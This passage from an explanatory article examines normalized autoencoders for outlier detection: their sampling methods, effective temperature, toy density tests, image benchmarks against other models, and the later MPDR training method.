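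When the sampler ran for longer, the images became oversaturated and unrealistic, and their energy fell far below that of real images. Nijkamp and colleagues found this in every earlier model of the kind that they examined, and they conclude that such a model does not even approximate the density of its training data. Their companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), discards the learned energy and keeps the short chain as an image generator. This does not help with outlier detection, which needs the energy.

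Correct sampling is possible but takes a lot of computation. Nijkamp and colleagues needed about 20,000 sampling steps per update when starting from noise, or 500 with persistent chains and carefully tuned noise.

Yoon and colleagues observed these failures in NAEs trained on a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussians. Persistent chains do not always fail, however. In *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, the CMS Collaboration (2025), which runs one of the large detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, used them with 5 percent restarts and 10 steps per update, and reports that they sampled the model's density accurately. The data were jets, sprays of particles from collisions, with eight features each.

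### On-manifold initialization

Yoon and colleagues solve this by choosing better starting points, which the structure of an autoencoder makes possible. If an input has squared reconstruction error e, its reconstruction lies on the decoder manifold at distance √e from the input, so every input with low error is close to the manifold. A search for reconstructed outliers can therefore start on the manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the input space.

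The reverse is not true, since the autoencoder may copy some of its own outputs badly. The search therefore needs to find the parts of the manifold where the error is low. Each latent point z has an on-manifold energy

H(z) = l(decoder(z))

which is the error the autoencoder makes when it tries to copy the image decoded from z. On-manifold initialization uses this energy as follows. The numbers are those for MNIST.

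1. Choose a starting point in the latent space. With probability 0.95, it comes from a replay buffer that holds the endpoints of 10,000 earlier latent chains. Otherwise, it is a new random point.
2. Run a Langevin chain of 10 steps in the latent space, using H as the energy, and store its endpoint in the buffer.
3. Decode the endpoint into an image.
4. Run a second Langevin chain from that image, this time for 50 steps in the input space, using the ordinary reconstruction error.
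5. Use the final image as a negative sample and update the weights to raise its error.

The second chain is needed because p is a density over the whole input space, while the decoder manifold is a thin surface within it. Typical samples from p lie near that surface rather than on it.

The replay buffer amounts to persistent contrastive divergence in the latent space. A latent chain continues through 20 updates on average before a random restart, which makes 200 steps in the MNIST setup, at 10 steps per update. Random restarts also do less harm here than in the input space, because the decoder maps even a random latent point onto the manifold, whereas random pixels are far from any image that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

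For images, Yoon and colleagues use a spherical latent space. The encoder divides each output vector by its length, so every latent point lies on a sphere of radius 1, and the sampler returns to that sphere after each step. Because the sphere has a finite area, the sampler can draw starting points uniformly from all of it. An unbounded space has no uniform distribution, and Gaussian draws in many dimensions almost never land near the center. Yoon and colleagues say the sphere's effect on what the network learns needs more study.

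In *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2023) used a three-dimensional latent space restricted to a sphere, so they had only a two-dimensional surface to search. They could plot the error over the whole surface and see where the chains went. With dozens of latent dimensions, random restarts cover the sphere much more thinly, and a small region of reconstructed outliers can go unnoticed throughout training.

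The method also needs a reasonable decoder manifold from the start, so Yoon and colleagues first train the network as a plain autoencoder, for 100 passes through the data on MNIST and 120 on CIFAR-10. They found this stage essential for images but unnecessary for two-dimensional data. Right after it, the negative samples for MNIST are images that the plain autoencoder reconstructs well even though they don't look like digits. The samples come to resemble digits as NAE training proceeds.

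### Departures from maximum likelihood

On-manifold initialization shortens the chains but does not guarantee that their endpoints follow p. Researchers also change the sampler and the loss to keep training fast and stable. Dillon and colleagues write that stabilizing the training takes "serious effort".

One change is to make the gradient term stronger than the theory prescribes. When σ² differs from 2λ, a long chain with small steps still samples a Gibbs density, but at the effective temperature

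T_eff = T σ²/(2λ)

In the linear example, cutting σ² to a quarter of the correct value lowers the chain's variance from about 2 to about 0.5. The draws concentrate more around the peak of the density and reach it sooner.

| Setup | Latent steps per update | Input-space steps per update | Initial T_eff/T in input space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, MNIST | 10 | 50 | 0.000125 |
| Yoon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 40 | 0.00002 |
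| Das and colleagues, jet images | 30 | 30 | 0.00014 |
| CMS Collaboration, jet features | none | 10 | 0.063 |

Dillon and colleagues warn that a low temperature biases the samples toward regions with low reconstruction error, which is true relative to the original density. But T appears in the gradient only as an overall factor, so training with samples at T_eff is maximum likelihood training for the density exp(−l(x)/T_eff)/Z, which is also normalized. In the linear example with T_eff = 0.25, training settles at w² = 0.75 instead of 0.5. The error at x = 10 falls from 25 to 6.25, but the ranking of inputs stays the same.

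For images, the effective temperature is more sensible than the stated one. Yoon and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of pixels, so the energy lies between 0 and 1. At the stated temperature of 1, the density of the best-reconstructed image could be at most e (about 2.72) times that of the worst, a distribution far too even to describe handwritten digits. At the initial effective temperature for MNIST, the ratio can reach e^8,000. That temperature corresponds to pixel noise with a standard deviation of about 0.22 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

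A very low temperature has a more serious effect. As T approaches zero, T times the loss approaches

E_data[l(x)] − (lowest error of any input)

This objective penalizes every outlier with a lower error than the inliers, however small its region, so it directly discourages reversed rankings. But the identity map also minimizes it, because every input then has the same error. Lowering the temperature therefore increases the penalty on outliers with lower error than the inliers but reduces it on outliers with the same error. Nijkamp and colleagues saw the energy in their own networks collapse toward a constant when the sampler had too little noise and its chains started from data or from the endpoints of earlier chains.

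Other changes do not correspond to any single temperature. For images, Yoon and colleagues reduce the noise at each step of the input-space chain. By the fiftieth step on MNIST, the effective temperature has fallen by another factor of 2,500, and the chain is close to plain descent toward the nearest low-error image. They also clip the gradient at 0.01 so that a steep slope cannot move the chain too far in one step. Where clipping takes effect, the drift no longer follows the slope of log p, so the chain would sample a different distribution even if it ran forever.

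Adding the same constant to every energy leaves the density unchanged, because Z absorbs the constant. Dillon and colleagues point out that maximizing the likelihood therefore does not stop the errors on data and negative samples from growing together. To prevent this, Yoon and colleagues add the average squared energy of the negative samples to the loss. With their settings, a negative sample with energy E contributes −E + E², so training pushes its energy toward 0.5 and the errors cannot grow without limit. But the gradient of this penalty generally does not vanish when p equals the data density, so the penalty shifts the optimum away from the data density.

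### What remains of the claim to be normalized

The Gibbs formula still defines a normalized density with these changes, because Z is always finite when inputs are limited to pixel values between 0 and 1. For the same reason, a plain autoencoder on such images also defines a normalized density, as does the identity map, whose density is uniform. An NAE differs because its training accounts for the normalization constant, which discourages low reconstruction error away from the data. Short chains, clipping and penalties make this effect approximate.

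As a result, the density that an image NAE defines through its reconstruction error may not be close to the data distribution. During training, researchers monitor the average error on data minus the average error on negative samples, but Nijkamp and colleagues found that this difference can stay near zero while the density is badly wrong. A better check is to run the sampler much longer than in training and see whether its samples still look like data.

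Their networks had no decoder manifold to supply starting points, so their results do not show that NAEs fail this check. To generate new images, Yoon and colleagues run the latent chain without the replay buffer for eight times as many steps as in training, and most of the resulting images are recognizable. This is evidence that the latent search finds sensible regions, but it does not show that the samples occur in the right proportions or that no region remains where the model reconstructs outliers.

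A detector can still be useful when its density is inaccurate. When a negative sample lands on an outlier that the autoencoder reconstructs well, training raises that outlier's error, even if the sampler visits such regions too often or too rarely. But the optimality proof no longer applies to the detector, so only tests on outliers can show how well it works.

### Computing cost

Sampling takes up most of the training time. A plain autoencoder needs one forward and one backward pass per update, whereas the MNIST NAE first runs 60 Langevin steps, each of which needs at least one backward pass. On a single V100 GPU, Yoon and colleagues report 10 minutes per epoch on MNIST and 500 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10. They train for 50 epochs, which takes about eight hours for MNIST and seven for CIFAR-10, not counting the initial training as a plain autoencoder. Dillon and colleagues tuned their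 chains so that a model for jet images trains in under 15 hours.

At test time, an NAE requires the same computation as a plain autoencoder of the same size. Scoring an input takes one pass through the encoder and decoder, with no sampling. Z doesn't have to be computed, because it does not affect the ranking.

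## Toy problems with a known density

Nobody knows the true density of real images, so researchers cannot check directly whether an NAE has learned it. They can check this on two-dimensional data by choosing a density and drawing the training points from it. Two dimensions also make Z easy to compute by summing exp(−l(x)/T) over a fine grid. The tests use mixtures of Gaussians, which have no outliers in the strict sense, so they measure how well a model learns a density rather than how well it detects outliers.

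### Eight clusters in a ring

Yoon and colleagues used a mixture of eight Gaussians, evenly spaced around a circle of radius 2.83. The density at the center of the circle is less than a ten-thousandth of its value at the peaks. They trained a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and an NAE with the same architecture. They turned the plain autoencoder's reconstruction error into a density with the Gibbs formula, integrating over the square from −4 to 4 in each coordinate, so that they could compare all three.

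The plain autoencoder assigned significant probability to the regions between clusters because it reconstructed points there with low error. The variational autoencoder also assigned some probability there, although its density is normalized. The NAE's density matched the true density well.

Another experiment used a latent space of three dimensions, one more than the input, so the network had no bottleneck. The plain autoencoder came close to the identity map. An exact identity map would have a constant density of 1/64 on this square. The NAE did not become the identity map, even though its architecture allowed it. This is good evidence that normalization can stop a network from copying every input even without a bottleneck.

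The NAE's success depended on how the sampler chose its starting points:

| Method | Where the chains start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive divergence | Training points | The density has a false peak in the middle, which no chain reaches |
| Persistent, no restarts | Endpoints from the previous update | The chains bunch together and the density oscillates |
| Persistent, with restarts | Previous endpoints, occasionally random noise | The samples look right, but the density is poor |
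| On-manifold initialization | Low-error points on the decoder manifold | Both the samples and the density look right |

The starting points matter so much because a chain that starts at a training point is unlikely to reach a false peak at the center of the ring. In the standard settings for this problem, an input-space chain takes 30 steps and adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 at each one. The noise alone moves a point by about 0.55 in each coordinate, while the center is 2.83 away from every peak.

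Yoon and colleagues judged these results by eye and did not measure the error. In *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023) later measured how accurately two energy functions fit the same kind of ring. One was the single output of an ordinary network, and the other was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. They trained both with a newer method, which moves data points along the decoder manifold of a separate autoencoder and teaches the model to recover the originals. Over 10,000 grid points, the reconstruction error gave the more accurate density because it put less probability away from the manifold. Both energies define normalized densities, so the difference comes from the form of the energy. The NAE's good fit may therefore come partly from its autoencoder structure, not only from normalization.

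### Two clusters, measured in detail

Das and colleagues made a much more detailed comparison in August 2026. The true density was an equal mixture of two Gaussians centered at (1.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), with variance 0.5 in each coordinate. They trained an NAE on 500,000 points, again with three latent dimensions for two-dimensional inputs. They learned the temperature along with the weights, because a wrong temperature would make the density too sharp or too flat.

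The learned and true log densities had a correlation of 0.979 on an even grid of 250,000 points. Correlation doesn't change if the learned values are all too large by the same factor, so Das and colleagues also measured the relative error of the log density at 250,000 new points drawn from the mixture. The error was below 10 percent for most of these points.

This 10 percent limit allows larger relative errors in the density where the density is lower. At the peaks, the log density is about −1.8, so a 10 percent error in it changes the density by about 20 percent. Where the log density is −10, a 10 percent error changes the density by a factor of 2.7.

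Most of the points with larger errors lay near the peaks or in the tails. The strict limit partly explains the errors near the peaks, but the NAE also slightly underestimated the density there. In the tails, the errors exceeded even a looser limit, probably because the NAE had little data there. Only about two of the 500,000 training points should fall more than five standard deviations from the center of their own cluster. Once the model fits well, negative samples are about as rare in that region, so training has little influence on the reconstruction error there.

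Tails matter for outlier detection because outliers would lie there. If the reconstruction error stopped rising beyond the data, or fell again, a distant outlier could score like an inlier. But a detector only has to rank points correctly, so its density estimates can be inaccurate. For example, if a point has a true log density of −20 and the model gives it −18, the model overestimates the density by a factor of about seven, but almost every inlier still has a higher density.

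A mixture of Gaussians is also a favorable test for an NAE. The mixture's negative log density grows roughly with the square of the distance from the data. A network of ReLU units becomes linear far enough out in any direction, so its squared reconstruction error usually grows the same way. A density with heavier tails or sharp edges would be harder to match.

Das and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 250,000 NAE samples from 250,000 drawn from the true density. Its AUC was 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected if the two distributions matched. With about 75,000 test points of each kind, chance would typically move the AUC by less than 0.002, so the distributions do differ slightly.

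The classifier test is a weak check on outliers. Suppose a model puts a thousandth of its probability on a region where the true density is zero. This would raise even an ideal classifier's AUC only from 0.5 to 0.5005.

A model can also produce good samples when its density is wrong, as Nijkamp and colleagues found both with images and in two dimensions. In two dimensions, they ran chains of 100 steps from random noise, adding noise with standard deviation 0.01 at each step, which was too little for data with a standard deviation of 0.15 in the narrowest direction. The samples matched the true density, but the learned density was far too sharply peaked. With persistent chains of 500 steps and noise of 0.125, the learned density was close to the true one. Comparing the densities directly therefore gives stronger evidence for the NAE than the classifier's AUC does.

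### A Bayesian version with uncertainties

A single NAE doesn't indicate where its density is unreliable, so Das and colleagues built a Bayesian NAE. It learns a probability distribution for some of its weights instead of a single value for each. They draw these weights 100 times and compute the log density of an input with each draw. They use the average as the estimate and the spread as its uncertainty.

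Only the last layer of the decoder is Bayesian, because training became unstable with more Bayesian weights. The other weights have fixed values, so the spread does not include uncertainty about them.

At test points drawn from the mixture, the Bayesian NAE was more accurate than the ordinary one. The classifier test gave an AUC of 0.522, although this figure varies between training runs. The uncertainties were slightly too small. For example, the true log density lay inside the 68 percent intervals somewhat less than 68 percent of the time.

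On the even grid, which gives remote regions as much weight as the peaks, the intervals were too narrow in every region, and generally more so away from the peaks. The uncertainty grew with distance from the data, but not enough to cover the error.

In the two corners of the grid farthest from both clusters, the Bayesian NAE's log density did not match the true value, whereas the ordinary NAE's matched it well in the tails. Das and colleagues add that this behavior varies between training runs. This is a serious weakness for outlier detection, since users most need reliable warnings in regions without training data.

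### The dual-NAE test

All of these comparisons require a known density or, for the classifier test, good samples from the model. Das and colleagues propose another check for real data, the dual-NAE test, which requires training data from two distributions, A and B. They train one NAE on each and subtract the log densities:

log p_A(x) − log p_B(x) = E_B(x)/T_B − E_A(x)/T_A + C

If both NAEs have learned the right densities, the difference in their energies, each divided by its own temperature, equals the log-likelihood ratio up to the constant C = log Z_B − log Z_A, which is the same for every input.

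A classifier can estimate the same ratio without using either NAE. Suppose it is trained on equal numbers of examples from A and B, and outputs the probability c that an input x came from A. If c is accurate, c/(1 − c) equals p_A(x)/p_B(x). The test is whether this estimate agrees with the one from the NAEs.

In the toy version, A is a standard Gaussian at the origin and B is the mixture of two clusters. Both densities are known, so Das and colleagues could use the exact ratio instead of a classifier. The ratio is 45 at the origin and about 0.1 at the two peaks of B. Across test points from both distributions, the correlation between the NAEs' log ratio and the true one was 0.987. Das and colleagues set C to zero and still found close agreement, which suggests the two normalization constants were nearly equal.

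The largest errors occurred where at least one of the NAEs had little training data. One such region lies between the two clusters of B, where A is dense. One model's errors in the tails of its distribution can therefore make the ratio inaccurate even at points typical of the other distribution.

The test can also miss errors that both models share. If two image NAEs gave a blank image a density a million times too high, the error would cancel in the ratio. The NAEs would pass the test, but both might fail to detect the blank image. Das and colleagues compare the ratios only at points from A and B, so the test provides no direct evidence about a third kind of input. They also apply it to particle jets, where the true densities are unknown.

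### What changes in higher dimensions

The toy problems show that an NAE can learn a density accurately when the sampler works well. They are weaker evidence about images, partly because sampling is easier in the toy problems. In both, the noise and step size follow the theoretical rule, and a Metropolis–Hastings test corrects the input-space chain. Das and colleagues also use 100 input-space steps per update for two-dimensional points, over three times as many as for 1,600-pixel jet images.

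Two-dimensional problems also leave out a major reason why outliers can get high likelihoods. In thousands of dimensions, a slightly narrower region has far less volume, so the same probability gives it a much higher density. In two dimensions, making a region 1 percent narrower in each direction raises its density by only 2 percent. Any visible false peak must then hold a noticeable share of the probability, so a good sampler will find it.

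Even in two dimensions, the comparison covers only the grid. Das and colleagues compute Z on the square from −4 to 4 and keep their samples within 4.5 of zero in each coordinate. An autoencoder that reconstructed the point (1000, 1000) perfectly could pass all of their tests. Pixel values have fixed limits, so images cannot lie arbitrarily far from the data, but the space within those limits is far too large to cover with a grid.

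Tests with a known density are also possible in many dimensions. Yu, OuYang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences*, built a 784-dimensional density by centering narrow Gaussians on 100 MNIST digits. They trained energy-based models on it with several methods and estimated Z by importance sampling, which reweights samples from another distribution.

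The true density has an average negative log-likelihood of about −688 nats. The best method that did not use the true density during training reached −684. Denoising score matching, a common method that learns the slope of the log density by removing noise, reached only −536. Its log density at a data point was therefore about 152 nats too low on average, a factor of about 10^66 in density.

Yu and colleagues found that methods that learn only from slopes can fail even in one dimension when two clusters are far apart. The slopes within each cluster do not determine how much probability each one holds, and there is little data between the clusters to supply the missing information. Langevin chains also follow slopes, so an NAE may have similar trouble if its latent chains rarely move between clusters. Yu and colleagues did not test an NAE, but their mixture would be a useful next test because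 it resembles MNIST and researchers can compute its true density at any outlier.

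## Image benchmarks of the normalized autoencoder

Benchmarks on real images test whether an NAE scores outliers higher than inliers. Yoon and colleagues ran the first such tests in their 2021 paper, using handwritten digits and small color photographs.

### Holding out one digit

In the digit experiments, they trained each model on nine of the ten MNIST digits and used the missing digit as the outlier. This is harder than it sounds, because the nine remaining digits contain most of the strokes needed to draw the tenth. They repeated the experiment for every digit and gave all the autoencoders the same architecture. The table shows the AUC for four held-out digits and the average over all ten:

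| Model | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized autoencoder | 0.919 | 0.949 | 0.975 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.131 | 0.661 | 0.542 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| Variational autoencoder (reconstruction error) | 0.391 | 0.860 | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.839 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.030 | 0.483 | 0.307 | 0.497 | 0.545 |
| Glow | 0.014 | 0.364 | 0.326 | 0.426 | 0.505 |

The NAE had the highest AUC for eight of the ten digits. On the digit 3, a Wasserstein autoencoder (a variant with a regularized latent space) beat it by 0.001. On the digit 8, the variational autoencoder scored 0.946 and the NAE scored 0.929.

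The digit 1 was the hardest for every model in the table. Yoon and colleagues suggest that autoencoders can build a 1, 4, 7 or 9 by recombining parts of other digits; a 4 laid over a 7, for instance, looks much like a 9. A 1 needs only a single straight stroke, which several other digits contain. It is also mostly black, so the autoencoder can make large errors on only a few pixels. As a result, the plain autoencoder reconstructed an unfamiliar 1 better than a familiar digit in 87 percent of pairs. Glow's AUC was 0.014 because it assigns higher likelihood to simple images, as it does with house numbers.

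The NAE's scores are averages over ten training runs. For the digit 7, the average AUC is 0.975, with a standard error of 0.024. Since an AUC cannot exceed 1, that much spread means at least one run scored below 0.8.

### Photographs as inliers

Yoon and colleagues then trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet32, a set of over a million varied photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The outliers included images of a single random shade of gray:

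| Inliers | Outliers | NAE | Plain autoencoder | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Constant gray | 0.963 | 0.006 | 0.384 | 0.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.920 | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.074 |
| CIFAR-10 | FashionMNIST | 0.819 | 0.650 | 0.222 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.887 | 0.655 | 0.419 | 0.639 |
| ImageNet32 | Constant gray | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.413 | 0.000 |
| ImageNet32 | SVHN | 0.985 | 0.102 | 0.169 | 0.027 |
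| ImageNet32 | FashionMNIST | 0.994 | 0.915 | 0.856 | 0.004 |
| ImageNet32 | CelebA | 0.949 | 0.325 | 0.479 | 0.238 |

The plain autoencoder and the two likelihood models all scored gray images and house numbers as less anomalous than the inliers, while the normalized autoencoder (NAE) ranked them correctly. Every model had an AUC of 1.0 on random noise, so broken training did not cause the failures.

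The variational autoencoder did well on held-out digits but not on photographs, where its AUC was only 0.191 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

### The same density with a different sampler

The digit experiments also included NAEs trained with the two standard samplers. The average AUC was 0.679 with contrastive divergence, which starts its chains at training images, and 0.682 with persistent contrastive divergence, which continues earlier chains. Neither is meaningfully better than the plain autoencoder's 0.677. Both did slightly worse than the plain autoencoder on the digit 1.

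These NAEs have the same density formula and architecture as the successful one, so defining a normalized density gained almost nothing here by itself. The gain came from a sampler that found well-reconstructed outliers, so that training could raise their error. However, all three NAEs used the same step sizes and noise levels, and the standard samplers might do better with settings chosen for them.

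Results for IGEBM, an energy-based model whose energy is the single output of a convolutional network, support the same conclusion. IGEBM is also normalized in principle and trained with negative samples, but it has no decoder manifold from which to start its sampling chains. Yoon and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.371 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.192 against constant gray images.

The exact figure for IGEBM is uncertain, however. Yilun Du and Igor Mordatch introduced the model in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) and reported an average AUC of 0.62 over several outlier sets, compared with 0.47 for PixelCNN++. In a 2023 paper, Yoon and colleagues themselves list a published value of 0.63 for SVHN, so IGEBM models scored below chance on that dataset in one set of runs and above chance in another.

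Strict normalization alone does not explain the NAE's success, since Glow and PixelCNN++ enforce normalization exactly, without any sampling, and still fail on SVHN. Because of its low effective temperature, NAE training may penalize simple outliers in tiny regions that exact maximum likelihood would barely affect. If so, the NAE succeeds partly because its training departs from the theory. Raising the sampler's noise toward the theoretical level, with smaller steps and longer chains, would test this.

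### Pre-training, latent chains and latent size

Yoon and colleagues varied one component of the method at a time. They used the digit 9 as the outlier and a shorter training run of 20 epochs (passes through the data). Without pre-training as a plain autoencoder, NAE training raised the AUC only from 0.486 to 0.552. After 10 epochs of pre-training the final AUC was 0.754, and after 50 it was 0.945. Longer pre-training did not improve the AUC further.

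Changes to the latent search also had large effects:

| Latent steps per update | Replay buffer | Latent space | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Sphere | 0.957 |
| 50 | Yes | Sphere | 0.944 |
| 10 | No | Sphere | 0.936 |
| 50 | No | Sphere | 0.952 |
| None | No | Sphere | 0.839 |
| 10 | Yes | Unbounded | 0.662 |

Without a latent chain, the sampler decodes a random latent point and starts from the result. This gave an AUC of 0.839, far above the plain autoencoder's. Searching the latent space for low-error points raised the AUC by about 0.1. The differences among the top four rows are too small to interpret, since single runs of the main digit 9 experiment had a standard deviation of about 0.016.

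Replacing the sphere with an unbounded latent space lowered the score by almost 0.3, more than removing the latent chain did. The Gibbs formula is the same in both cases, so this is further evidence that the result depends on how well the sampler searches. But the shape of the latent space also changes what the encoder and decoder learn, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

The size of the latent space matters for both kinds of autoencoder:

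| Latent dimensions | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.626 | 0.748 | 0.825 | 0.614 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| NAE | 0.591 | 0.550 | 0.723 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.732 |

With eight dimensions or fewer, the plain autoencoder was the better detector. Each NAE starts as a plain autoencoder, so the additional training apparently made these small detectors worse. With 16 to 128 dimensions, the NAE beat the best plain autoencoder of any size. This wide range helps in practice, because finding the best size for a plain autoencoder requires outliers.

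### Is inductive bias the explanation?

Yoon and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to inductive bias rather than to likelihood itself. In their view, Glow, PixelCNN++ and variational autoencoders favor simple images, while NAE training disfavors them because they tend to lie on the decoder manifold, where the sampler searches. They add that other energy-based models, which also use likelihood, detect outliers better than these three.

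The paper's results give this last point limited support. IGEBM beat Glow on SVHN and CelebA but did worse on constant gray images and FashionMNIST, and all four of its AUCs were below 0.5. In the sampler comparison, the successful and unsuccessful NAEs had the same architecture, so inductive bias can explain the difference between them only if the term includes the training procedure.

Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, independently tested whether energy-based models have an advantage. They trained the models in three ways and compared them with normalizing flows on image and tabular data. On average, models trained with contrastive divergence did 11.9 percent better than the flows. Those trained with VERA, which uses a separate network to supply samples, did 4.3 percent better, and those trained with sliced score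 matching, which needs no samples, did 4.3 percent worse. They concluded that energy-based models offer no consistent advantage.

The study measured average precision, treating inliers as the class to find. Its figures are consistent with inlier and outlier test sets of equal size, for which chance is 50 percent and a completely reversed ranking scores 31. With CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, the flow scored 32, close to the minimum. Contrastive divergence averaged 61, but with a spread of 25 between runs, so a single run is weak evidence about the method.

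Architecture and features had clearer effects. Elflein and colleagues added bottlenecks that cut the features to a fifth of their original size after every block of the network. This improved detection of natural-image outliers under all three training methods, by 15 to 20 percent with CIFAR-10 as inliers. Training on a classifier's features instead of pixels raised scores on natural outliers by 54 percent on average. These results support the view that inductive bias matters, as Kirichenko and colleagues found for flows. They also show that an energy-based model does not acquire a useful bias automatically.

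### Limits of the 2021 comparison

Yoon and colleagues trained the networks on inliers alone but used outliers to choose the settings. For the held-out digits, they chose settings that detected constant gray images well. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, they used MNIST digits padded to 32 × 32 pixels. None of these images appeared in the final tests on those inlier sets, but most of the outliers that did are also simple, so the choice favors detectors that catch simple outliers. FashionMNIST in particular resembles the padded digits, since both show small gray objects on black backgrounds.

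This way of choosing settings also hurt the plain autoencoder. Its AUC for the digit 9 was 0.537 in the main comparison but could reach 0.825 with eight latent dimensions, which would cut the NAE's lead from about 0.40 to 0.11. The comparison was fair in that both methods had the same information, but the averages overstate how much better an NAE is than a plain autoencoder with well-chosen settings.

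Yoon and colleagues also trained the competing models themselves, including a small version of Glow. Their PixelCNN++ had an AUC of 0.074 on SVHN, lower than the published value of 0.32 that they list in 2023. Their Glow had an AUC of 0.260, close to the 0.24 in the same list and well above the 0.083 that Serrà and colleagues found. All of these values are below 0.5, so the reversal appears with every baseline, although the size of the NAE's lead depends on which one is used.

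The detection tests used images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. On faces of 64 × 64 pixels, Yoon and colleagues tested only image generation. They measured it with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better matches. The NAE scored 94 and a variational autoencoder scored 48. An NAE can evidently detect outliers well without generating images especially well, but the result gives little reason to think that it learns an accurate density for larger images.

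### Manifold projection-diffusion recovery

In 2023, Yoon and colleagues replaced the NAE's training method with manifold projection-diffusion recovery (MPDR), which they also used for their density measurements on the ring of eight Gaussians. An NAE's sampler has to find low-error points anywhere on the decoder manifold, while MPDR starts each search from a training image and moves away from it along the manifold.

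It uses two networks. One is an ordinary autoencoder, trained in advance and then frozen, which supplies the manifold. The other supplies the energy. Each update has four steps:

1. Encode a training image x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its latent code. Call the result z̃.
2. Run a short Langevin chain in the latent space, starting from z̃.
3. Decode the endpoint and run a second short chain in the input space.
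4. Lower the energy of x and raise the energy of the final image.

The training objective is the recovery likelihood, the probability of the original image given its perturbed code. If f is the frozen encoder, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | z̃) ∝ exp(−E(x) − ‖z̃ − f(x)‖²/(2σ²))

The second term favors images whose codes are close to z̃, so the sampler only has to explore part of the input space. The normalization constant of p(x) cancels because it is the same for every x. The recovery likelihood has its own constant for each z̃, and training uses the negative samples to estimate that constant's gradient.

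Yoon and colleagues prove that maximizing the recovery likelihood recovers the true density for any frozen autoencoder and noise level. The proof assumes unlimited data and an energy network that can represent the true density. In practice, they multiply the second term by 0.0001 in the latent chain. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they drop it from the input-space chain because its gradient added patterns like adversarial noise to the images. The proof does not cover these changes. The resulting method resembles contrastive divergence with starting points moved along the decoder manifold.

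The distance of that move strongly affects detection. Yoon and colleagues varied σ with the digit 9 held out and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers flagged. About a tenth of the test images are 9s, so random guessing would score about 0.1. The area was 0.098 at σ = 0.01, 0.330 at 0.1 and 0.558 at 0.3. With 32 latent dimensions, noise of 0.3 turns a code on the sphere by about 60 degrees, while two random codes are typically 90 degrees apart. The best negative samples therefore started far from the training images.

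The 2023 paper tested two kinds of energy, a single network output (MPDR-S) and the reconstruction error of a second autoencoder (MPDR-R). With digits held out, the areas under the precision-recall curve were:

| Held-out digit | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.062 | 0.204 | 0.259 | 0.125 | 0.113 |
| NAE | 0.802 | 0.648 | 0.716 | 0.789 | 0.441 |
| MPDR-S | 0.764 | 0.823 | 0.741 | 0.857 | 0.478 |
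| MPDR-R | 0.844 | 0.711 | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.569 |

These results make the high AUCs of 2021 less impressive. The NAE had an AUC of 0.934 for the digit 9, but the area here is only 0.441. A detector with respectable error rates can still raise mostly false alarms. For example, if it catches 80 percent of 1,000 outliers and wrongly flags 10 percent of 9,000 inliers, it flags 800 outliers and 900 inliers.

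For CIFAR-10, they used three frozen autoencoders with 32, 64 and 128 latent dimensions. They also scored the NAE published in 2021 again. Its AUC on SVHN was 0.935, close to the original 0.920. The table gives AUCs, with a dash where they list no value:

| Outliers | IGEBM (published values) | NAE | MPDR-S | MPDR-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.63 | 0.935 | 0.986 | 0.981 |
| Constant color | 0.39 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
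| Textures | 0.48 | 0.747 | 0.658 | 0.798 |
| CelebA | – | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 0.632 | 0.558 | 0.635 |

MPDR-S and IGEBM use the same energy network, so comparing them tests the inductive-bias argument better than the 2021 results do. The new training raised the AUC on SVHN from 0.63 to 0.986 without using reconstruction error as the energy. Detecting simple outliers therefore does not require an autoencoder as the energy function, although one still guided the choice of negative samples. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Yoon and colleagues also altered images partway through the sampling chains. The reconstruction energy did better on textures, faces and CIFAR-100, so the form of the energy matters too.

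CIFAR-100 contains photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but of different classes. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, the NAE's AUC of 0.632 was no better than the 0.63 published for PixelCNN++. The NAE's large advantage on house numbers and gray images disappeared when the outliers were about as complex as the inliers. CLEL, an energy-based model that also learns features by comparing altered versions of images, did better, at 0.716. Telling one kind of photograph from another seems to need information about what the pictures show, which normalization does not supply.

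MPDR's performance also depends on its frozen autoencoder. With a single autoencoder, the AUC of MPDR-R on SVHN was 0.827 for 32 latent dimensions and 0.989 for 128. Using several autoencoders reduces the risk of a bad choice. Yoon and colleagues suggest monitoring training by how well the energy separates held-out inliers from random points on the decoder manifold, which requires no real outliers.

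### Independent tests on industrial images

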